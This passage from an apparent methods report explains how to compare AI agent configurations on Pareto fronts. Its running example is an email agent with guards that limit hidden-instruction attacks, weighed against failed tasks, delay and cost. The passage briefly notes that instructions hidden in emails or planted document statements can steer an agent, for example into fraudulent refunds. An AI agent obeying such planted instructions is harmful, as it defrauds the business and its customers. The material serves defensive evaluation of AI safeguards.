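If two options are equally likely to be better on each objective, independently of the other objectives, the chance that one is better on all of them is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/8 for four and 1/512 for ten. In simulated problems, Allmendinger and colleagues found that under 5% of all options were on the front with two objectives, about 50% with seven and over 99% with twenty. A front that contains nearly every option gives an overseer almost no help in choosing between them.

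Real objectives are correlated. Delay and cost often rise together, so one option more often dominates another, while security and usefulness often conflict, which makes dominance rarer. Adding five versions of delay would therefore enlarge the front less than adding five unrelated measures, but it would also add less information.

Plotting more than two objectives is also hard. Thees, Müller and Templ (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off Curve*, compare displays of privacy risk and usefulness for anonymised data. They point out that with five measures of each, plotting every risk measure against every usefulness measure would take 25 plots. Averaging the measures into one risk score and one usefulness score reduces the axes to two, but which options are on the front then depends on how the analyst scaled each measure. It is safer to work out dominance from the full table and mark the front's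 members on whatever plots people find readable.

Krishnamachari advises researchers to choose one main measure and a few secondary ones before testing, and to report them all even if some turn out badly. For the email agent, the firm could keep its four columns, measure delay as tail latency and put details such as memory in a separate table. Fixing the columns in advance would prevent the firm from later adding a column that favours the configuration it already prefers.

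### How many tests are enough

Each figure in the table comes from a limited number of tests, so another round would give slightly different figures. For a measured rate p from n independent tests, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the firm ran 100 attacks against C and 9 succeeded, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91/100), or about 5.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 3% to 15%. This formula works badly near zero. If none of the 100 attacks succeeded, it would give a margin of zero, even though 100 attacks can't prove that the guard never fails. The Wilson interval, which Wan and colleagues use, runs from 0 to 3.7% in that case.

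To tell two rates apart, the firm needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tests of each configuration. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the rates are really equal (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). For the running example:

| Comparison | Rates (%) | Tests needed per configuration |
|---|---|---|
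| A and C, attack success | 30 and 9 | about 50 |
| C and E, failed tasks | 12 and 16 | about 1,200 |
| A and B, attack success | 30 and 26 | about 2,000 |
| C and E, attack success | 9 and 10 | about 13,500 |

A hundred attacks are enough to show that the checking model in C works, but far too few to show that the small filter in B does anything or that C stops more attacks than E. Even if the true attack success rates are exactly 9% for C and 10% for E, E would have the lower measured rate in about 36% of tests with 100 attacks on each system. E would then appear on the front, although C actually dominates it.

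The firm can save effort by running the same attacks against both configurations, which Krishnamachari recommends wherever the design allows. Attacks that succeed against both, or fail against both, then cancel out. If 2% of attacks succeed only against E and 1% succeed only against C, the firm would need about 2,350 attacks to detect the difference, instead of 13,500 for each configuration. It might decide not to test for a difference this small, since one percentage point either way would probably not change its choice.

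These calculations assume that each attack is an independent test. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 attacks by placing each of 20 hidden instructions in 50 emails, and 10% succeed. If success depends only on the instruction, the firm has only 20 independent observations. The margin of error is then about 13 points, not the 1.9 the formula gives for 1,000. Placing the same 20 instructions in more emails would not reduce it. A larger sample also would not correct a poor judge or an unrealistic choice of attacks, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about whether a test measures the right thing than about sampling error.

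### Why the best results are often too good

The best of many noisy measurements is usually best partly because of luck. Suppose the firm tests ten guards, each with a true attack success rate of 9%, on separate sets of 100 attacks. The lowest measured rate will be about 5% on average. If the firm picks that guard and honestly reports 5%, it will understate the true rate by nearly half.

A front is especially prone to this error because it is made up of the best measurements on several objectives at once, sometimes from thousands of configurations. To correct for it, the firm should choose configurations using one set of tests, measure the chosen ones again on new tests, and report the second set of figures to the overseer, even though they will usually look worse.

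Ng and colleagues ranked 40 configurations by quality and compared each with its neighbour. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only 12 of the 39 pairs differed reliably, so a higher rank may not mean better quality. One configuration on their front takes 103.3 seconds and costs $0.0214 per query, compared with 23.1 seconds and $0.0123 for the GPT-5-mini configuration in the table above. It stays on the front because its quality score is 0.010 higher. For another pair of configurations, the 95% interval for the difference in quality ran from −0.015 to +0.019. If the uncertainty is similar for this pair, the slower configuration may be on the front by chance.

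The simplest way to show this uncertainty is to draw error bars on each point along both axes. But error bars can overlap even when the difference between two configurations is reliable, and they do not show an overseer which points belong on the front. For that, the firm can use the bootstrap, which imitates repeated testing. The firm randomly resamples its existing test results, allowing repeats, and recomputes the front. After several thousand rounds, it reports how often each configuration was on the front.

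Suppose the firm tested each configuration on its own sample of 100 attacks and 100 legitimate tasks, and knows the delays and costs exactly. A, C, D and F would be on the front in almost every round. B would be on it in about three-quarters of rounds, because in the rest A would match or beat it on both attacks and failed tasks. E would be on it in nearly half. A plot could show these percentages beside the points, or draw the uncertain points in a lighter shade. The overseer could then see that the case for C over A is strong, but that 100 attacks leave doubt about whether B's filter is worth having.

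## How is a front computed for a deployed system?

The simplest way to compute a front is to list the available configurations, measure each one on the same workload and discard those that another dominates. For the email agent, the firm could run the same 500 ordinary emails and 100 test attacks through all six configurations. It should alternate between configurations, because rented models often answer more slowly at busy times of day. If it tested A at night and C at noon, it might blame the checking model for extra delay caused by the time of day.

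### Comparing every pair

Once the firm has its measurements, a short procedure finds the front:

1. Take a configuration x from the list.
2. Compare it with each other configuration y in turn.
3. If y dominates x, delete x and move on.
4. If no such y turns up, keep x.

The configurations that remain are the front. It is safe to delete x immediately, because y also dominates everything that x dominates.

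With n configurations there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. One pass through the m objectives shows whether either member of a pair dominates the other, so the whole job takes at most

m × n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. That is 60 for the email agent's six configurations and four objectives. For 10,000 configurations, the number sampled in *Rethinking Query Optimization*, it is about 200 million, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. With only two objectives there is a faster method: sort the configurations by delay, then go down the list and keep each one whose attack success rate is lower than all those before it.

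Testing costs far more than filtering. If each test costs 5 cents, testing one configuration on 500 emails and 100 attacks costs $30. The firm would pay $180 to test six configurations and $300,000 to test 10,000.

Researchers have used this list-and-filter method to choose hardware. In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) ran small open models on three set-ups: a compact Nvidia Jetson computer, a server with a graphics processor, and the same server using only its ordinary processor. Each combination of model and hardware answered 1,531 multiple-choice questions in each of five runs. On accuracy and delay, other options dominated every configuration that used only the ordinary processor, as expected, since the same model gives much the same answers on faster hardware. Some of those configurations might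 return to the front if hardware price were a third objective.

Almost all of the points on the front came from the server with the graphics processor, and one came from the Jetson. Khatib and colleagues added 30 or 60 milliseconds per token to the server's times to represent the delay in sending text to a distant user. This made the Jetson more competitive because it sits beside the user, but the server stayed on the front for the more accurate models. The added delays were assumptions and were probably too long. At 30 milliseconds per token, a 100-token reply arrives 3 seconds later, but in practice a server can send one token while it generates the next.

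*Engineering Sustainable Agents* applied the method to five programming tasks on three machines, with 40 or 48 configurations for each of the 15 pairs of task and machine. The objectives were accuracy, energy and delay. The 15 fronts contained 66 configurations in total, about a tenth of those tested:

| Design | Configurations on a front |
|---|---|
| Model called directly, with no agent | 36 |
| One agent | 23 |
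| Two agents | 6 |
| Four agents | 1 |

On average, the four-agent designs took about six times as long as direct calls and used about six times as much energy. They were also the most accurate on average at finding vulnerabilities in code, but seldom by enough to be on a front. The study only tested models with up to 20 billion parameters, and larger models might benefit more from the extra agents.

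In two of the 15 pairs, the front was a single configuration that beat or matched all the others on every objective. Both pairs were for writing code, where one configuration solved every problem, was the fastest and used the least energy. Those cases had no trade-off to show an overseer, at least on the three objectives measured.

### Evolutionary search

Each new choice multiplies the number of configurations. If the firm can pick from ten models for the agent, ten for the checker, five filter settings and four sets of permissions, it has 2,000 configurations. Testing them all at $30 each would cost $60,000.

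Evolutionary search tests some configurations, then combines the settings of the best ones to make new candidates. The best-known version for several objectives is NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. With a population of 20, it works as follows:

1. Test 20 random configurations.
2. Make 20 new ones. Each takes some settings from one good configuration and some from another, with an occasional random change. Test these too.
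3. Sort all 40 into layers. The first layer is the front of the 40. Remove it, and the front of what remains is the second layer, and so on.
4. Fill the next population of 20 from the first layer, then the second, until there is no more room. If a layer only partly fits, prefer the configurations with the most distant neighbours, so that the population stays spread out.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then report the first layer.

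The sorting needs no weights. It puts five of the email agent's six configurations (A, B, C, D and F) in the first layer and E in the second.

The main drawback of NSGA-II is the number of tests it needs. Fifty rounds of 20 new configurations would cost the firm about $30,000, half the price of testing everything, and might still miss part of the front. The method is better suited to problems where each test is cheap, such as a simulation, or where there are millions of options.

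### Measuring a front by its hypervolume

To tell whether a search is making progress, the firm needs to compare whole fronts. The usual measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that the front dominates, up to a reference point chosen in advance. With two objectives, this is an area.

Take three configurations with these delays in seconds and attack success rates in per cent: (1, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 1). Let the reference point be (11, 11). The region can be cut into vertical strips, each reaching from the lowest attack success rate available at that delay up to 11:

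| Delay (s) | Lowest attack success rate available (%) | Height of strip | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 to 11 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The total is 35. Without the middle configuration, the first strip runs from 1 to 10 with a height of 1, and the total falls to 9 + 10 = 19. The middle configuration therefore adds 16, while the other two add 5 each.

These contributions depend on the reference point. If it moves to (20, 20), the middle configuration still adds 16, but each end configuration now adds 50. A search designed to increase hypervolume would then explore the extremes more.

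A configuration that is worse than the reference point on any objective adds nothing. If the firm set the reference point at 50% failed tasks, configuration F would no longer count, even though it is on the front. Whoever sets the reference point therefore judges which options are worth finding.

### Bayesian optimisation

When each test is expensive, a search can use past results to predict which configuration is most worth testing next. This is called Bayesian optimisation. For several objectives, a common version works like this:

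1. Test a small set of configurations spread across the options.
2. For each objective, fit a statistical model that predicts the result for any untested configuration and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations give similar results.
3. For each candidate, calculate how much it would increase the hypervolume on average, given those predictions.
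4. Test the candidate with the highest expected increase, add the result to the data and update the predictions.
5. When the budget runs out, discard the dominated configurations and report the rest.

Suppose the firm has tested only (1, 10) and (10, 1), with the reference point at (11, 11). One candidate will almost certainly come out at (8, 8), which would add 4 to the hypervolume. Another is equally likely to come out at (6, 6), which would add 16, or at something worse than the reference point, which would add nothing. Its expected increase is 8, so the search tests this riskier candidate first. Real predictions cover a continuous range of outcomes, but the calculation still weights each possible increase by its probability.

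In the master's thesis *MALBO*, Sabbatella (2025) used this method to choose a model for each role in a team of research agents. Models have no natural order, so Sabbatella described each one by numbers such as its price and benchmark scores. The search generated an ideal set of numbers for each role and assigned the role to the real model with the closest numbers. Teams tested during the guided phase cost over 45% less on average than those tested during the initial random phase, with similar accuracy.

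Random teams are easy to beat, since many of them use expensive models where cheap ones would do. Each team also attempted only ten tasks, so one lucky success would raise its score by ten percentage points. Teams that used the same model in every role were a harder comparison, and some mixed teams matched the best accuracy at up to 65.8% lower cost.

Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, searched for ways to configure a system that answers questions using passages it finds in documents. The search could vary the model, the length of the passages and other settings. Its four objectives were cost, delay, "safety" and "alignment". They compared several search methods on financial and medical questions, with 50 configurations per search and five repetitions. The Bayesian searches spread the first 20 configurations evenly across the possible settings and used predictions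 to choose the other 30.

The Bayesian searches reached a clearly higher hypervolume than random or evenly spread sampling. The gap opened after the 20th configuration, when the guidance began. The version designed for noisy measurements did best. The researchers also measured the configurations on questions not used in the search, which reduces the risk of favoring configurations that scored well by luck.

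### Searching for which model should fill which role

Another way to save tests is to ask a poor configuration only a few questions before dropping it. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Model for Which Role?*, did this for workflows in which several models each have a role, such as planning or checking. Their method starts by asking every configuration four questions. Two searches then take turns, one looking for better answers and the other for lower cost, and they share their results. At each turn, the next few questions go to the configuration that looks most promising after allowing for the cost of testing it, since a configuration that is expensive to run is also expensive to test.

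Xie and colleagues worked with eight sets of recorded results, with between 23 and 1,681 configurations each. Because the records were complete, they knew the true front and could check what the search found. For two of the sets, which cover questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) and mathematics problems (MathQA), the averages over 20 runs include:

| Test set and objectives | Share of full testing cost (%) | Reported configurations that were on the true front (%) | Members of the true front found (%) |
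|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: quality and cost | 10 | 97 | 58 |
| HotpotQA: quality and cost | 30 | 99 | 74 |
| HotpotQA: quality, cost and delay | 30 | 99.6 | 80.3 |
| MathQA: quality, cost and delay | 30 | 100 | 54.1 |

Nearly every configuration the search reported belonged on the front, but the search missed between a fifth and almost half of the front's members. This is partly because it is designed to report a configuration only if it still looks good when its estimated quality is lowered and its estimated cost raised to allow for uncertainty. An overseer could therefore trust the options shown but should not assume that there were no others.

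A high hypervolume does not rule out such gaps. In a check on new questions from two of the other sets, the reported configurations kept at least 99.93% of the true front's hypervolume but missed a third of its members. The missing members add little hypervolume because they lie close to others, but one of them might be the only option that meets a firm's limits. The firm could reduce this risk by using part of the search budget to test configurations near those limits.

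### Knee points

Once a front is known, analysts often recommend its knee, the point where it bends most sharply. Up to the knee, a small sacrifice on one objective brings a large gain on another, but further gains beyond it require much larger sacrifices.

Jung, Ricky and Chatni (2025), in *3D Optimization for AI Inference Scaling*, compared the knee with other ways of picking a point. They simulated systems that generate several answers to each question and keep the best. More answers raise accuracy, cost and delay together, so dominance rules out almost nothing and the selection rule makes the decision. For a simulated version of GPT-5, with limits of $0.50, 60 seconds and at least 93% accuracy, four rules gave three different choices:

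| Selection rule | Answers generated | Accuracy (%) | Cost ($) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy within the limits | 16 | 97.7 | 0.349 | 43.1 |
| Knee | 8 | 96.8 | 0.174 | 21.5 |
| Closest to perfect accuracy at no cost or delay | 4 | 96.0 | 0.087 | 10.8 |
| Highest product of scores for accuracy, cost and delay | 4 | 96.0 | 0.087 | 10.8 |

Across all the simulations, the system cost 58% less and had 63% less delay at the knee than at its most accurate setting, and lost only one or two percentage points of accuracy. Jung and colleagues conclude that the knee gives the best balance. However, the simulations assume that the system always recognises its best answer, at no extra cost. A real system would sometimes choose wrongly, so it would gain less from generating more answers.

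The more basic problem is that the knee depends on how the analyst scales the axes. Suppose a front has three configurations:

| Delay (s) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 36 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 36 | 4 |

On ordinary axes, the middle point is the knee, because going from 4 to 12 seconds removes 24 percentage points of attack success, while the next 24 seconds remove only 8. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the three points lie on a straight line with no knee, because each step triples the delay and cuts attack success to a third.

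A firm whose customers give up after 15 seconds might choose the middle configuration. A bank might prefer to wait 36 seconds, because 8 fewer of every 100 attempted attacks would succeed. Both would be reading the front correctly. Recommending the knee means deciding that an 8-point reduction in the attack success rate is not worth another 24 seconds, which is a value judgement even if a formula is used to find the knee.

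In the simulations, Jung and colleagues scaled cost and delay by the limits for each use. When they changed those limits for the same simulated GPT-5, the knee moved from 8 answers to 24 in one case and 32 in another. Whoever sets the limits therefore strongly influences what the formula recommends. One case had no knee because only two configurations met the limits, too few to form a bend.

### None of these studies measures attacks

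None of the six studies in this section reports an attack success rate, so their fronts can't show how much security a faster or cheaper configuration loses. Two of them include something that could be mistaken for such a rate. The vulnerability task in *Engineering Sustainable Agents* tests whether a system can find flaws in other people's code, which is weak evidence of whether an attacker could take over the system itself.

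In *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, "safety" means that the documents given to the model support its answer, and "alignment" means that the answer is helpful. Both measures are useful, but a system could score well on them while under attack. If an attacker planted a false statement in one of the documents, an answer that repeated it would count as supported. Barker and colleagues define both terms clearly and acknowledge that their measures leave out data leaks, but an overseer who saw only a chart with an axis labelled "safety" could easily assume it covered attacks.

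The firm could add attack success to any of these methods as one more objective. Filtering would work as before, but a guided search might do less well. It predicts a configuration's results from those of similar configurations, but a single permission can change security abruptly. If the email agent gains access to the refund system, fraudulent refunds become possible, and tests run without that access would reveal little about the risk. The firm could run a separate search for each set of permissions to address this.

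### Untried configurations and unfamiliar workloads

A computed front covers only the configurations someone thought to include. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, one task was to extract the fixed pattern from lines in a computer's activity log. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised average accuracy from 3.4% to 54.3%. If the researchers had tested only prompts without examples, they would probably have missed the configurations that got over 80% right, and the front would not have shown that anything was missing.

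Every search leaves something fixed. Barker and colleagues did not vary the instructions given to the model, although they say these strongly affect the quality of answers. Sabbatella chose models for three of the team's five roles and kept the models for the other two fixed to make the search manageable. An overseer could ask the firm what it held fixed and why. For the email agent, the most important design missing from the search might be one that cannot issue refunds and passes those requests to staff.

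The front also depends on the workload. Barker and colleagues found that no configuration was best for both their financial and medical questions. Khatib and colleagues sent one short question at a time and warned that their rankings may not hold when many users share a machine.

A different workload can change the trade-off even if the front keeps the same members. Suppose each of the firm's test emails takes two steps. The agent needs 2 seconds per step, C's checking model adds 4 seconds per step, and B's filter runs once and takes 1 second. C therefore takes 12 seconds and B takes 5, as in the original table. If real customers send more complicated requests that take four steps, C takes 24 seconds and B takes 9. The extra delay for C's better protection grows from 7 seconds to 15, and an overseer who approved C based on the test might have decided differently.

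The firm can check for such changes by repeating the measurements on a sample of recent email. It should measure E again as well as the configurations on the front, because an option that an earlier test ruled out can join the front when the workload changes.

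## When does a weighted sum give the wrong answer?

Firms often use a weighted sum to pick a single recommendation from a front. For the email agent, no set of weights gives configuration B the best score, even though B is on the front. If the firm chose by weighted sum and showed the overseer only the winners, the overseer would not learn that B was available.

### Which options a weighted sum can select

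*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) states two theorems about what a weighted sum can do. The paper studies how to design structures such as bridges.

If every weight is positive, the option with the lowest weighted sum is on the Pareto front. Suppose that y dominates x. Then y is no worse on any objective and better on at least one, so its weighted sum is lower than x's, and x cannot have the lowest sum. If a weight is zero, that objective doesn't affect the sum, and a dominated option can tie for the lowest sum.

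The converse holds only under a condition. Let U be the set of all combinations of measurements that some available option matches or beats:

U = { u : for some x ∈ X, fᵢ(x) ≤ uᵢ for every i }.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If U is convex, every option on the front has the lowest weighted sum for some choice of weights, some of which may be zero. If U is not convex, some options on the front may not have the lowest sum under any weights. *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the usual terms, calling a point on the front supported if some weighted sum selects it and unsupported otherwise.

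The geometry is easiest to see with two objectives. The hypervolume example in the previous section had three configurations, (1, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 1), where the first number is the delay in seconds and the second is the attack success rate in per cent. If delay has weight w and attack success has weight 1 − w, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line on a plot of the two, and lines closer to the bottom left corner have lower sums. The configuration with the lowest sum is the first one the line touches as it slides outwards from that corner. Changing the weights only changes the tilt of the line.

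The middle configuration lies slightly above the straight line between the other two, so the sliding line always reaches one of them first. The two ends score 10 − 9w and 1 + 9w, which average 5.5, so at least one of them scores 5.5 or less. The middle one scores 6 whatever the weights, so a search guided by weighted sums would never find it. Yet it added 16 to the hypervolume, while each end added only 5, so a search guided by hypervolume would rank it highest.

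With three objectives, the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2020) explain in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* that a weighted sum can still reach a point only if a hyperplane can touch the set there without cutting through it.

### Why no weights select B

Four objectives are hard to draw, but an average shows that B is unsupported. Take 80% of A's measurements, 10% of C's and 10% of D's:

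| | Failed tasks (%) | Delay (s) | Attack success (%) | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% C, 10% D | 12.7 | 4.7 | 25.3 | 2.5 |
| B | 14 | 5 | 26 | 3 |

The average is lower than B on every measure, so for any positive weights

0.8 s(A) + 0.1 s(C) + 0.1 s(D) < s(B).

At least one of A, C and D must score no more than this average, so that option beats B. Rescaling a column would not change this, because measuring delay in milliseconds instead of seconds has the same effect as multiplying the weight on delay by 1,000.

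B has 4 percentage points fewer successful attacks than A, but also 4 points more failed tasks, an extra second of delay and an extra cent of cost. To prefer B to A, the firm must therefore put more weight on a point of successful attacks than on a point of failed tasks. But with those weights it should prefer D to B, because D has 22 points fewer successful attacks and only 21 points more failed tasks, and is also faster and cheaper. No weighted sum therefore chooses B, even though the firm might want a compromise between A and D.

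### Why evenly spaced weights give uneven results

An analyst can try to trace a whole front by minimizing a weighted sum many times with different weights. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for why this misses parts of a front that is not convex. It also explains why the method works poorly even on a convex front, where evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced solutions.

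The weights in a weighted sum set the slope of the sliding line, and on a smooth convex front the method selects the point where the front has that same slope. A wide range of weights gives almost the same solution where the front curves sharply, but a small change in the weights moves the solution a long way where the front is nearly straight.

Suppose that the firm can adjust a guard continuously, and that the attack success rate in per cent is 144 divided by the delay in seconds. (The three configurations in the previous section's example of a knee lie on this curve.) If w is the weight on delay, the lowest weighted sum is at a delay of

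d = 12 × √((1 − w)/w).

Five evenly spaced weights give these results:

| Weight on delay | Delay (s) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 18.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

None of the five results in the table falls between 18 and 36 seconds. To get evenly spaced delays of 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 seconds, the firm would need weights of about 0.90, 0.50, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.10, which it could not guess without already knowing the curve. An overseer who saw only the table might attribute the gap to the technology, when the choice of weights caused it.

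Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tested the weighted sum on two artificial fronts, one convex and one concave, using 99 evenly spaced weights on each. On the convex front, the solutions bunched near the ends, and Frommann's formula for the curve implies that 52 of the 99 weights select an end point exactly. On the concave front, every weight selected an end point. The answer there jumps from one extreme to the other as the weight passes 0.5, so two analysts who disagreed slightly about the weights could make opposite recommendations, and neither would mention the options in between.

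Choosing the weights one at a time reduces the unevenness. Raimundo and colleagues build on a 1979 method that takes two neighbouring solutions, finds the weights that give them equal sums, and searches for an option with a lower sum. On the guard's curve, the method would start from the ends at 4 and 36 seconds, where equal weights lead to a setting at 12 seconds. It would then search between 4 and 12 seconds and find a setting at 6.9. This spreads the searches well but still cannot find unsupported points. With the three configurations from the hypervolume example, the method would try equal weights, find no sum below 11, and stop without reporting the middle configuration.

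### Do AI systems have fronts like this?

A firm choosing from a list of separate models and guards never meets the convexity condition, unless one option beats or matches all the others on every objective. It must either install a whole checking model or leave it out. If the only options were (1, 10) and (10, 1), the point halfway between them, (5.5, 5.5), would be outside the set U, because neither option matches it on both objectives.

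A front that fails the condition can still have supported points. On the email agent's front, four of the five configurations can win under some set of weights. A, C and D each won under one of the sets in the first section, and F wins if the weight on failed tasks is small enough. The condition guarantees that every point is supported, so without it the firm has to check which ones are.

Adjustable settings, such as a filter's strictness, fill some of the gaps but can leave dents. Each pair of model and guard produces its own curve as the firm changes the setting, and the overall front switches from one curve to another where they cross. When De Weer and colleagues minimised pairs of quantities such as a structure's volume and maximum stress, the front consisted of pieces from several families of designs, and it could have dents or breaks where one family replaced another. Their evidence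 comes from mechanical engineering, but the same thing can happen wherever a designer combines a choice between types with a continuous adjustment.

In *AE-LLM*, Tanaka, Ito and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of techniques that make language models faster and smaller, such as storing the parameters at lower precision, and plotted accuracy against delay. They claim that the resulting fronts are non-convex, and take this to show that "simple interpolation between extreme configurations is suboptimal".

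This reasoning seems backwards. Interpolating between the two extremes is a poor choice on a convex front, because the straight line between them runs through worse results than the front itself. Interpolating looks better when the front has a dent, since the line then runs through better results than the options in the dent. (If Tanaka and colleagues mean averaging the settings rather than the results, we can't infer the shape of the front from the outcome.) They also describe "cliffs", where a small gain in accuracy adds a disproportionate amount of delay. At the accurate end of a front, these are ordinary diminishing returns, as expected on a convex front.

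The main results from Tanaka and colleagues cannot show whether their fronts have dents. For each of eight models, they list five configurations, and the one that AE-LLM selected beats three of the others on accuracy, delay, memory and energy. Only AE-LLM's choice and the model's default settings are left on the front. For LLaMA-2-70B, the default is 82.5% accurate and takes 185.2 milliseconds, while AE-LLM's choice is 82.3% accurate and takes 92.5 milliseconds. Neither can be unsupported, because each is best on at least one measure and wins if that measure gets nearly all the weight. Tanaka and colleagues also define the best configuration as the one with the highest weighted sum of accuracy and normalised costs, which would rule out any options in a dent.

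Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) call the shape of the Pareto front "an empirical question" in *Harmony Harness*. In their system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a coding agent's harness, the software around the agent's model, including its prompts, tools and checks. Each version gets one score for the share of tasks where its code works and another for the share where its code withstands a known exploit.

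On 30 tasks, the front after two rounds contained two versions. One scored 70.0% for both working code and security, and the other scored 56.7% for working code and 76.7% for security. In the third round, better engineering improved one objective without harming the other, producing a version that scored 70.0% for working code and 76.7% for security and dominated all the others. A weighted sum with suitable weights could have found every version on these fronts, because neither front had more than two points.

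There is therefore little evidence either way on whether the fronts of deployed AI systems have dents. *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts, gives a sounder reason not to rely on a weighted sum: the shape of the trade-off is unknown before the search. But a firm that has already measured its options can work out the front directly and see which options on it a weighted sum would miss.

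### Two methods that can select B

The threshold method optimises one objective while the others must stay within set limits. Suppose the firm will accept at most 15% failed tasks, 6 seconds of delay and 4 cents per task:

minimise f₃(x), subject to f₁(x) ≤ 15, f₂(x) ≤ 6 and f₄(x) ≤ 4.

C and E are too slow and too expensive, and D and F fail too many tasks. Of the remaining two, A lets through 30% of attacks and B 26%, so the method selects B. De Weer and colleagues show that the threshold method can reach every option on a front of any shape, because the analyst can set the limits equal to that option's measurements.

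The method has drawbacks. If the limits are too strict, nothing qualifies. For example, no configuration of the email agent has both a task failure rate of at most 11% and an attack success rate of at most 10%. If a limit is too loose, it has no effect. The method also doesn't distinguish between options that meet the limits, even when some do better than required. Yu and colleagues point this out about a version of their search with a hard constraint, which raised security only from 56.7% to 60.0%.

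The weighted Chebyshev method judges each option by its worst weighted result instead of its total:

minimise max { w₁(f₁(x) − z₁), …, w₄(f₄(x) − z₄) }.

The values zᵢ form a reference point, usually the best result imaginable on each objective. For the email agent, let them all be zero, and let the weights be 1/14, 1/5, 1/26 and 1/3, which are one divided by B's own measurements:

| Configuration | Failed tasks | Delay | Attack success | Cost | Largest | Sum |
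|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 3.33 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| C | 0.86 | 2.40 | 0.35 | 2.33 | 2.40 | 5.94 |
| D | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 2.50 | 3.92 |
| E | 1.14 | 2.60 | 0.38 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 6.79 |
| F | 7.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.14 | 7.14 |

The Chebyshev method selects B because B has the smallest maximum, while a weighted sum with the same weights selects A. This recipe works for any option on the front whose measurements are all positive. To score below 1, another option would have to beat B on all four measures, and then B would not be on the front. For an option with a measurement of zero, such as F, the analyst can move the reference point slightly below zero.

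*Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (Kaya and Maurer, 2023) states that, with positive weights, the Chebyshev method can reach every option that no other option beats on all objectives, whether or not the front is convex. This set is slightly larger than the front because it also includes options that another option equals on some objectives and beats on the rest. The Chebyshev method can therefore return an option that is not on the front, and so can the threshold method. Frommann avoids this in the Chebyshev method by adding a weighted sum multiplied by 0.001, which is just enough to break ties.

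Under the Chebyshev method, improving anything but the worst result leaves the score unchanged. If A's failed tasks fell from 10% to 1%, its score would stay at 1.15, because attack success would still be its worst measure. Chebyshev weights are also harder to explain than those in a weighted sum, which are exchange rates between objectives. A Chebyshev weight only determines how quickly a shortfall on one objective becomes the worst one.

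If the Chebyshev score is the right measure, choosing by weighted sum instead does limited damage. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) shows that, with n objectives, the largest weighted result of the option a weighted sum picks is at most n times the lowest available. This is because the largest of n non-negative numbers is never more than their sum, and their sum is never more than n times the largest. The email agent has four objectives, so the bound is a factor of 4, but A's largest weighted result is only 15% above B's.

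Yu and colleagues also found little practical difference between the two rules, as one would expect on fronts with so few points. Before any search, 46.7% of tasks had code that both worked and was secure. This share rose to 70.0% with a weighted sum and to 63.3% with the Chebyshev method alone, a gap of two tasks out of 30. Their full system, which combines the Chebyshev method with other improvements, reached 76.7%. They present this as a matched comparison of the rules in the main text, but write in the appendix that the rule alone is not the source of their advantage.

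### Can the firm mix configurations instead?

The best defence of the weighted sum is that the firm does not need B. It can send each email to A, C or D at random, with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. The averages in the earlier table then describe a real system that beats B on all four measures, so B is not on the Pareto front if such mixes are allowed.

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses this argument to justify how it draws fronts of accuracy against cost. An operator can pick one agent with probability p and another with probability 1 − p to achieve any trade-off on the line between them. The chart therefore shows the convex hull, which bridges every dent in the front with a straight line. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) draws the results of its large comparison of agents in the same way. An overseer looking at such a chart would not see unsupported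 options as part of the front.

The argument is correct for averages, because the average result of a random mix of options equals the same mix of their average results. Once the firm counts every possible mix as an option, the set U is convex, so a weighted sum can reach every point that remains on the front.

Mixing options can even make agreement possible when no single option is acceptable to everyone. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) consider stakeholders who each approve a deployment if its expected value to them reaches a minimum. In one example, each of three options fails to satisfy one of three stakeholders, but all three stakeholders accept a mix of the options in shares of 25%, 60% and 15%. They suggest a firm might send 90% of its traffic to a high-performance, high-risk model and 10% to a very robust one.

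The argument fails for anything that is not an average. Suppose that each configuration always takes the time shown in the original table. The mix and B then compare as follows:

| | 80/10/10 mix | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay (s) | 4.7 | 5 |
| 95th-percentile delay (s) | 12 | 5 |
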